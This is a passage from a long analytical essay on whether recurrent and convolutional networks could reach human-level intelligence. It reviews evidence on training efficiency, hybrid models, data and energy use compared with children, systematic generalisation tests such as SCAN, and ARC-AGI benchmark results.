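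Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *M²RNN* that simplifying the cells prevents the numbers in the state from mixing within a layer, which makes the layer much less expressive. They add that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need, so processing the sequence in order may be faster. The simplified networks still kept some advantages of non-linearity. With a single recurrent layer, they learned to tell odd counts from even ones perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a transformer with a single attention layer did little better than guessing.

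*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) proposes a different solution. A transformer first learns to summarise the text so far in a fixed number of values that help predict what comes next. The recurrent network then learns to produce the next summary from the current one and the next token. Because the transformer has already supplied the summaries, the recurrent network can train on all positions at once, and the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the sequence. In small tests on children's stories, images and artificial tasks, this worked better than ordinary backpropagation. But the method requires a transformer to supply the summaries, and the recurrent network still needs some step-by-step training at the end to keep its small errors from accumulating.

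### How much of the transformer's lead came from hardware

A modern graphics chip has roughly 10,000 cores, and a recurrent network leaves most of them idle because it processes one token at a time. Gonzalez therefore says recurrent networks lost the "hardware lottery", in which the designs that suit the available machines succeed. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gave this sequential processing as a reason for abandoning recurrence.

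The ideas behind ParaRNN are much older than the transformer. In 1973 the computer scientist Harold Stone published an early form of the parallel scan, which he had developed for the ILLIAC IV, one of the first massively parallel computers. According to Gonzalez, all the necessary parts had existed for at least 30 years before two groups combined Newton's method with the scan in 2023. He thinks the delay was partly because the knowledge needed was scattered across several fields, and partly because each repetition of the calculation required too many computing resources on earlier machines. With different software and chips, laboratories might have trained large recurrent networks much earlier.

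Hardware may also have kept the networks' memories small. In an ordinary recurrent network, doubling the length of the state quadruples the number of weights connecting the old state to the new one. If these weights no longer fit in a chip's fast internal memory, the chip must repeatedly fetch them from slower memory. Graphics chips also work best when they multiply large blocks of numbers. Mishra and colleagues calculate that if a chip processes four sequences at once but its multiplication units are built for 16, 75% of the arithmetic in the recurrence is wasted.

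To test whether small memories were the problem, they designed M²RNN, a non-linear network whose state is a table instead of a list. They compared it with other designs after training each on the same 100 billion tokens. The larger models had 7 billion weights but used only 1.1 billion for each token. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia articles:

| Design | 410 million weights | 7 billion weights |
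|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 33.74 | 17.65 |
| GRU | 25.80 | 14.80 |
| Transformer | 23.32 | 14.94 |
| M²RNN | 22.92 | 13.80 |
| Mamba-2 | 22.93 | 13.73 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 22.70 | 13.89 |
| M²RNN with some attention layers | 21.53 | 13.00 |

M²RNN did about as well as the linear recurrences, which supports the view that older networks were limited more by their small memories than by being non-linear. The GRU, which lacked ParaRNN's simplifications, did clearly worse than the transformer at the smaller size but matched it at the larger one. It was still poor at retrieving information. On retrieval, Mishra and colleagues found that networks whose state is a list scored about 20 percentage points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

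Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap in arithmetic operations, not training time, so poor use of parallel chips cannot directly explain it. An LSTM that needs 29 times as many operations would need them on any machine, and poor use of parallel chips would slow its training further. The later studies suggest that much of the gap came from small memories and too few layers, problems that researchers have since reduced. Hardware probably had more influence on which networks laboratories were willing to scale up.

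Gwern's conjecture that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" in place of GPT-3 therefore looks plausible for the newer designs. The LSTMs available in 2020 would probably have needed far more computation than anybody could afford, unless researchers had also found the later improvements.

### Mixing recurrence with attention

Hybrid models have produced the clearest gains over transformers. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, on up to about 6 trillion tokens, roughly as many as the comparable transformer Olmo 3. Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens, and the same loss on a collection of web pages with 35% fewer. Both models need about the same computation per token, so Olmo Hybrid reduced training compute by similar percentages.

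After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0% against 23.3%) but lower in programming (17.1% against 19.6%). After a further stage with selected data, it scored higher in both. When the researchers extended both models to long texts with the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9% on a test of retrieving and using information from texts of about 64,000 tokens. Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% with a newer method, which the researchers did not apply to Olmo 3.

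To see whether the advantage would last at larger scales, Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with about 60 million to 1 billion weights. They found no statistically clear difference between the exponents. When they then gave all three designs the same exponent, 0.22, the constant B, which measures the error from limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Loss falls so slowly with more data that the transformer would need about (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8 times as many tokens to close this gap.

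The researchers projected from the full formulas that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The transformer would need fewer tokens than the pure recurrent model at 1 billion weights but about 1.7 times as many at 70 billion. These projections are uncertain. At 10^22 FLOP, for example, the hybrid's predicted loss was 0.04 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. However, the formulas predicted the final losses of Olmo Hybrid and the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 to within 0.3%.

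Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns more from each token because it can represent more of the tasks that occur in text. Mishra and colleagues obtained a further gain by replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer in a hybrid with a non-linear M²RNN layer, which lowered the perplexity of the larger model from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by less than 6%. One slow layer among many fast ones may therefore provide much of the benefit.

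Several large open models now mix recurrence and attention, including Jamba, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, IBM's Granite 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. NVIDIA trained the largest version of Nemotron-H, which has 56 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens. Developers choose hybrids partly because hybrids need less memory when running, so their popularity alone does not show that they learn better.

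### Convolutional networks at scale

Convolutional networks also became much more efficient before transformers took over much of computer vision. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. They also report that Andrej Karpathy recreated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% by using modern training methods, without making the network larger.

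In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a convolutional network could classify images about as accurately as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. This challenged a common belief that vision transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, scaled better than convolutional networks. The team trained a family of convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, or at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The loss fell steadily as the computation increased. After further training on ImageNet, the best network classified 90.4% of the test images correctly.

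This is good evidence that convolutional networks can match transformers at classifying images. Still, developers of the largest vision models have mostly preferred transformers. The main model in Meta's 2025 DINOv3 release was a vision transformer with 7 billion weights. Meta also released convolutional versions, but they had fewer than 200 million weights and were trained to imitate the large transformer.

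Convolutional models have reached a much larger scale in genomics. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 9.3 trillion letters. It can read up to a million letters at once. Most of its layers use convolutions of different lengths, and a few use attention. Its developers reported that it trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than optimised transformers of the same size. Evo 2 shows that a mostly convolutional model can learn from this much data, but predicting DNA is a narrow task.

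Language has been harder for convolution alone. In 2023, Michael Poli and colleagues introduced Hyena, which replaces attention with very long convolutions and gates. A Hyena model with a few hundred million weights matched a transformer's loss with about 20% less computation. Later that year, Simran Arora and colleagues found that such models were much worse than transformers at recalling details from earlier in a text. A transformer with 70 million weights beat a gated convolutional model with 1.4 billion on one type of recall.

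Developers have since used convolution in language models mainly alongside other layers. Liquid AI's LFM2, a family of small models from 2025, combines short gated convolutions with attention. The version with 1.2 billion weights has ten convolutional blocks and six attention blocks. M²RNN uses convolutional filters that cover four tokens at a time to prepare the inputs to its recurrent layers.

### How far the tests reach

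Pure recurrent networks have been trained with much less computation than the leading AI models. One of the largest is Falcon Mamba, a linear recurrent network with 7 billion weights that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained on 5.8 trillion tokens in 2024. The table lists some of the largest documented training runs for each type of network. Most of its computation figures are estimates based on 6 FLOP per weight per token.

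| Type of network | Example | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear recurrent | ParaRNN's LSTM and GRU | 7 billion | 6 × 10^21 |
| Linear recurrent | Falcon Mamba | 7 billion | 2 × 10^23 |
| Recurrent with attention | Nemotron-H | 56 billion | 7 × 10^24 |
| Convolutional, for images | NFNet | Under 10 billion | At most 5 × 10^22 |
| Convolutional with attention, for DNA | Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2 × 10^24 |

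Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size would use about 400 times as much computation as Falcon Mamba's and more than 15,000 times as much as those of ParaRNN's networks. The newer recurrent networks have so far shown no sign that they are about to stop improving with more computing power, but nobody has published a test of a purely recurrent or purely convolutional network at the scale of the strongest models.

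## Whether inefficiency counts against the claim

People learn with far less data, energy and arithmetic than today's networks. This inefficiency might mean that such networks cannot reach human-level intelligence, that they could but nobody can supply what they would need, or only that reaching it would be expensive. The claim is about networks with "enough" computing power, but even unlimited computing power would not provide unlimited data.

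### A child's words and a model's tokens

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. DeepSeek trained its V4 language models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 trillion English words. At a million words a month, a child would need about two million years to hear that many.

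*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) advises treating such comparisons as order-of-magnitude estimates, because web text is unlike speech to a child, and children see, touch and interact. The models also learn programming, law and dozens of languages, which no three-year-old knows. A fairer test is to train a network on only as many words as a child hears.

### What networks learn from a child's share

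The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants can train a model on. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words and, since 2025, at most ten passes through them. The rules don't limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so entrants can use as much computation as they like on each pass.

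The BLiMP grammar test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". EWoK tests everyday knowledge in a similar way, with plausible and implausible scenarios. Guessing scores 50% on both.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry on the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the transformer that won in 2024. The best new entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, against up to 63.0 for GPT-BERT. Some models came close on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but all fell short of people on a broader test of language understanding.

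The 2026 entries still score poorly on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. In September, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported a score of 59.5%, the highest on the 100-million-word track at the time. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) found the same weakness in a small GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard. After training on all 2.8 million tokens, the model chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time but scored 50% on EWoK.

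Children do better than transformers even in grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested transformers on the rules for what words like "him" and "himself" can refer to. The models levelled off at about 75% with 100 million words, whereas children reach 90% by age six. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, add that ten passes through the training text give a model an advantage over a child, who hears each sentence once.

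Recurrent networks have done about as well as transformers under these conditions. For the 2024 challenge, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, trained five designs of 300 to 360 million weights on the same 10 million words:

| Design | BLiMP | Average of BLiMP, its supplement and EWoK |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN2 (linear recurrence) | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| xLSTM | 64.7% | 57.0% |
| Mamba | 64.4% | 56.7% |
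| Transformer | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| LSTM | 62.3% | 54.8% |

A year later, the same team compared xLSTM's linear memory with attention in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025). When trained on 10 million words, the recurrent model averaged 35.96 and the attention model 32.27. With 100 million words, the averages were 35.42 and 35.03. Nearly all of the larger lead came from one test of tracking the contents of boxes, whose scores vary a lot between runs. The team's final 100-million-word model, which also used some attention, scored 54.4 on language tasks in the official results, slightly below a plain GPT-2. Recurrence therefore does not cause the data gap or close it.

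### Chollet's definition of intelligence

For the AI researcher François Chollet, using data badly is a lack of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little ability to generalise. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes account of three things: priors, which are what the system has before it starts learning; experience; and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. In simplified form, the score for each task is

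skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two players start with the same small amount of knowledge and reach the same chess rating, the first after 1,000 games and the second after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is up to 10,000 times more intelligent at chess. More data would make the second player better without making it more intelligent. More computing power would make it more intelligent only if it could then learn more from each game.

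Anyone who accepts the definition can't dismiss the data gap as merely a practical drawback, and *Reading Without a Reader* concludes that under the definition it is a difference in kind. But the definition is disputable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on the definition may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. This concern applies to Chollet's own ARC-AGI puzzles (see "Whether such networks can reason about unfamiliar problems").

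Human-level general intelligence, as defined at the start, includes learning unfamiliar tasks. A finished system would fall short if it needed a million examples to learn what an employee learns in a week. If it could learn the job in a week, it would meet the definition, even if its original training had taken trillions of words. Chollet's measure would still count that training against the system. It would also count against people whatever evolution gave them, which nobody has quantified.

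### Evolution, the senses and learning from a few examples

The human genome could specify an excellent way of learning, but it is too small to hold a store of facts comparable to a network's training data. At up to 17 bits each, 32 trillion tokens come to as much as 68 terabytes, about 90,000 times what the genome holds. This weakens a common defence of networks, that evolution gave children a head start and so a network's training has to replace both evolution and childhood. Evolution also can't have prepared people specifically for reading, since writing is only about 5,000 years old.

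Frank's study suggests that children's head start at birth isn't the whole explanation either. He fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In this model, a child's odds of using a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. GPT-2 models that he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ near 1.

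Children may get faster at learning words because their memory and attention mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. Frank's statistical fit can't distinguish these causes. If the second matters, engineers may have to find both a good starting design and a training method that makes a network better at learning as it goes.

Children also receive a lot of data through their senses. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over four years, at 12 waking hours a day, two eyes would send about 160 terabytes, more than twice the upper figure for DeepSeek's text. But most of this is repetition, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also still become fluent speakers.

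So far, adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much. According to Charpentier and colleagues, no entry in BabyLM's image track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. Captioned photographs capture little of what a child senses, so this is weak evidence against the importance of the senses. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) makes the stronger objection that many of the tasks on which models do worse than people involve only language.

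The best defence against the charge of inefficiency is that trained large models can learn new tasks from a few examples in their input, without changing their weights. A finished system needs this kind of efficiency, called in-context learning, but developing it takes a lot of data. The BabyLM organisers found that their models were trained on too little data to do it reliably, and they cite research in which the attention circuits responsible appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

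Those circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Recurrent networks are bad at this sort of exact recall. In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion weights and found that purely recurrent ones matched transformers on many tasks but lagged on those that needed copying or in-context learning. This defence is therefore weaker for purely recurrent networks, though a hybrid of the two designs did better than the transformer on average.

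### Energy for running and for training

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 30 years. The table converts some energy costs of AI into the time one brain could run on the same energy:

| Use | Energy | Time for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a median text prompt, Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds |
| Training GPT-3, 2020 | 1,287 MWh | 7,300 years |
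| Training with 10^26 FLOP | About 100,000 MWh | 570,000 years |

Google published the first figure, and David Patterson and colleagues estimated the second. The third assumes chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and draw 1,400 watts, including their share of the power for servers and cooling.

A model can already use less energy than a brain would for the same work. The energy it needs to write several good paragraphs would run a brain for 43 seconds, and few people could write them that quickly. Long tasks are different, because a model may process millions of tokens to complete one. Training takes far more energy than a human upbringing, about 19,000 times as much in the largest case. But developers can copy a model after training it once, whereas every person has to learn separately. If training uses 100,000 MWh and the model has 100 million users, that is one kilowatt-hour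 per user, enough to run a brain for two days.

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $8 million, far less than the chips. Energy on this scale is only an expense, but it could make an extremely inefficient design infeasible. By the previous section's extrapolation, the older LSTMs would need 100,000 times as much computation, so one training run would use about a third of the world's yearly electricity.

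### The forecast of prohibitive computing costs

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues analysed 1,058 research papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. They concluded that the computing requirements of progress "along current lines" would "rapidly become technically and economically prohibitive".

One team's theoretical argument starts from the statistical rule that halving an error typically takes four times as much data. Deep networks have more weights than training examples, so the number of weights must also grow about fourfold. Training computation depends on weights multiplied by examples, so it grows at least 16-fold. In a 2021 article, the team reported that the actual increase in image recognition had been more than 500-fold, and took the difference as a sign that large improvements might be possible.

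Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests from different years on one scale to compare how much computation equally able models had needed. They estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold per year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated about threefold. At these rates, the requirement falls by a factor of about 240 to 7,800 over five years.

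Spending rose as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold per year. Computation per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold per year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The cost of the largest training runs must therefore have grown nearly fourfold per year. If a run cost $1 billion and that growth continued, a run five years later would cost more than $800 billion.

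Thompson and colleagues were therefore right that more computation alone couldn't sustain progress for long, and they had predicted that this limit would push researchers towards more efficient methods. Their forecast is no reason to think human-level intelligence is out of reach, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. This trend is less reassuring for convolutional and recurrent networks, because the estimates mostly describe transformers. Better data and training methods should help other networks too, but improvements specific to attention would not.

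The savings in computation have not reduced the need for data either. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V4 six years later.

### Marcus's argument that data will run out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects this growing need to outrun the supply. His argument in *Breaking news* has four steps:

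1. Neural networks generalise poorly beyond the region around their training examples.
2. They therefore need examples close to every kind of situation they will face.
3. The world keeps producing unusual situations, so no collection of examples covers them all.
4. The amount of data needed grows exponentially and will eventually exceed what exists.

Marcus cites a study in which models that combined images and text needed exponentially more data for steady gains. For instance, if every tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points to a model's score, going from 60% to 90% takes 1,000 times as many examples.

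The supply of text is limited. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for some repetition. DeepSeek's training set of 32 trillion tokens is about a tenth of that. If training sets keep growing as fast as they did between GPT-3 and V4, they will reach the limit in about three years.

Running out of new text would stop progress only if existing text weren't enough and nothing could replace new text. The first step of the argument is also too sweeping. The maze networks solved mazes far larger than any in their training, although they failed on mazes with loops. Marcus's example of driverless cars as "still just demos" is out of date, because Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver.

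### When computation can replace data

The simplest way to replace data with computation is to train on the same text repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit faded. By their formula, even unlimited passes are equivalent to having only about 16 times the original text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. By using larger networks, stronger protection against memorising and the combined predictions of many networks, they matched a standard method that had about five times as much data. These gains are useful, but the gap in data between children and large models is a factor of at least 10,000.

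A network can also learn from text written by another network. For their 2024 BabyLM entry, Haller and colleagues trained a second recurrent network partly on the predictions of a first one of the same size, which raised its BLiMP score from 69.4% to 72.1% with 10 million words. Text from a larger model may reduce the data needed even further, but only by passing on what that model learned from its own training data. GPT-BERT's winning 2024 entry took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a large language model, so its 100 million words carried some of the benefit of a much larger training set.

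Computation replaces human data completely when a program can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose network is convolutional, learned chess without human games by playing itself 44 million times in nine hours. The rules determined who had won, so every game provided correct feedback. Proof checkers and software tests provide similar feedback in mathematics and programming. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus accepts that this works in those fields but considers it unlikely to work in the "open-ended real world".

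Calculation can't supply facts that are neither in the data nor implied by it. For example, it can't reveal the rare side effects of a new drug that nobody has tested. People can't work these out by reasoning either, so this limit alone doesn't put a network below the human level. A network does fall short if it needs data from 10,000 patients to learn what a doctor learns from ten, because more computing power doesn't make the additional data available any sooner.

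## Whether such networks can reason about unfamiliar problems

Systematic generalisation is the ability to apply known parts and rules correctly in new combinations. For example, people who have just learned the verb "to fax" can immediately understand "fax it twice and then call me", even though they have never heard that sentence. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks inherently lack this ability. If they are right, more data and computing power would give a network more knowledge but would not enable it to handle anything really new.

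### The argument that thought needs symbols

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic version in 1988, in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units, rather than rules for handling symbols, explain how the mind works. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John.
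2. A symbol system explains why. It builds the first thought from separate symbols, using a rule that accepts any two names, so the same symbols and rule also produce the second thought.
3. A network that does not implement a symbol system has no such parts. One unit could stand for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated unit for "Mary loves John", and training could produce either without the other.
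4. If a network does implement a symbol system, the symbols explain the thinking and the network is only the hardware.
5. Networks therefore offer no alternative explanation of thought.

This argument is about what explains the mind, and it barely weakens the claim that a network could match one. The fourth step even allows for a network that thinks as systematically as a person. A recurrent network can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that handles symbols, so the open question is whether training would produce such a network.

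The second and third steps are also disputed. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols do not guarantee systematic thought, because a programmer could write a rule that accepts "John" only as the lover. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, showed how a network can represent the parts of a thought without having a unit for each whole thought. If John is the pair (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), a table with one row for the lover and one for the loved holds (1, 2) and (3, 1) for "John loves Mary", and the same rows in the opposite order for "Mary loves John". In general, the roles are also lists of numbers, and the network multiplies each word by its role and adds the results. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores its keys and values in much the same way.

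### Marcus's test outside the training range

Gary Marcus made the objection testable. In the late 1990s, he trained networks to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. After seeing 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 as 1010, people expect 1111 to give 1111, but a standard network outputs 1110.

This happens because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so training never changed the weights on that input. The output unit for that digit learned only to output 0. The other three output units learned to copy their digits, but each unit had its own weights, so their learning did not help the fourth.

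A convolutional network with a filter one digit wide would pass this test, because it uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about 1s in the first three positions also applies to the last. Marcus's result therefore depends on the network's design. But the convolutional network succeeds only because its designer built in the assumption that every position follows the same rule, and no single assumption of this kind will suit every problem.

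In 1999, Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can recognize a learned pattern in new syllables. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then paid more attention to new syllables that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that followed it, such as "wo fe wo". A simple recurrent network with one input unit per syllable failed because training had never adjusted the weights for the new syllables. Other researchers soon got recurrent networks to succeed, either by encoding syllables according to their sounds or by training the networks on other material first. Marcus replied that some of these networks had been given the rule indirectly.

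### SCAN and the word "jump"

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, which became a standard test in this dispute. It consists of about 20,000 simple commands, each paired with a series of actions. For example, "walk twice and jump left" means WALK WALK LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, to translate the commands into actions.

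After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In a second test, the training data included "jump" on its own and thousands of other combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run left", but no commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best recurrent network then got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. In another test, networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions had to produce between 24 and 48, and the best scored about 21%.

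A network can fit this training set perfectly by treating "jump" either as a special case or as a verb like "walk". Both solutions have the same training error, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Convolutional networks turned out to have a better bias here than recurrent ones. In 2019, Roberto Dessì and Baroni found that a convolutional network carried out about 69% of the new "jump" commands correctly, though its accuracy varied a lot from run to run.

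Changing the training helped even more. Also in 2019, Lake trained a recurrent network on many small versions of SCAN with the word meanings shuffled, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one version and RUN in the next. Since memorising meanings no longer helped, the network had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples and then combine the words. It carried out more than 99% of the new "jump" commands but still failed on most of the long ones. The network also had a memory it could search by comparing keys, which is a form of attention, so it was more than a plain LSTM.

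Lake and Baroni extended this method in 2023 and compared the resulting network with people. Participants saw 14 examples in an invented language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and then had to interpret new phrases. They gave the expected answer about 81% of the time. A network trained on 100,000 such languages, each with different rules, scored about 82% when the researchers sampled its answers at random from the likely ones. It also made similar mistakes, such as translating word by word. This is strong evidence against the view that networks cannot generalise systematically without built-in symbols. However, the network was a small transformer, not a convolutional or recurrent network, and it could not handle outputs longer than those in its training.

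### ARC-AGI puzzles

SCAN has one small vocabulary and a few rules. François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles so that each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. In this miniature version, digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty square, and slashes separate the rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 200 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 200 |
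| Second example | 050 / 000 / 040 | 000 / 050 / 040 |
| Test | 307 / 000 / 001 | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured squares fall until they hit the floor or another square, so the answer is 000 / 007 / 301. The rule "swap the top and bottom rows" fits only the first example. A solver must get every square right and usually has two attempts. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts should not help much.

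### Small networks that revise their answers

Two small recurrent networks drew attention to these puzzles in 2025. Like the maze networks described earlier, they are recurrent in depth, meaning they apply the same layers to the whole puzzle repeatedly.

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. One part updates quickly and another slowly, an arrangement they compared to the brain's. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights in only two layers. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch memory. Each round has three cycles, and in each cycle TRM updates the scratch memory six times and then uses it to revise the draft. A round is equivalent to 42 layers, and TRM can run up to 16 rounds.

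ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a yearly contest on the puzzles, gave the TRM paper its top paper award for 2025. It had published its own study of HRM, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, that August. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, somewhat below the 40.3% that its developers had reported on public ones. Its fast and slow parts hardly mattered, because an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points when run in the same loop. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer, especially during training. Much of HRM's skill was also specific to the test puzzles. It had trained on the examples that came with them, which is allowed, and when the foundation trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full training.

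Later networks did better, and some did as well without the loop. These are the developers' own scores on public puzzles:

| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million weights | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention, 7 million weights | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention, 19 million weights | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Small transformer, no loop | 44% | 7% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
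| Vision transformer combined with a U-Net | 60.4% | 11.1% |

The engineer Vakde trained the small transformer, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It matches TRM, so such scores don't require recurrence. The two best entries use convolution. The Universal Reasoning Model, from late 2025, adds short convolutions to a looped transformer. The other is a U-Net, a type of mostly convolutional network designed for images.

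HRM and TRM, often cited as successes for recurrence, both use attention to connect different parts of the grid. The version of TRM that replaces attention with fixed connections is closer to a pure recurrent network. It scored a third lower on the easier puzzles but still solved almost three in ten of them after training on very little data.

### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

Much larger systems have since solved most of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the original ones in 2020, but an early version of the company's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% at about $12 per puzzle.

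ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. One entry with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner.

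ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, and must work out what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July.

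By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on a version that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. While playing, it wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation. In December, Faisal reported scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard test, at 81.2%.

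These gaps show how much a model's score depends on memory. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model improved, with no change to the network itself, when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Their system scored about 99% on the public games.

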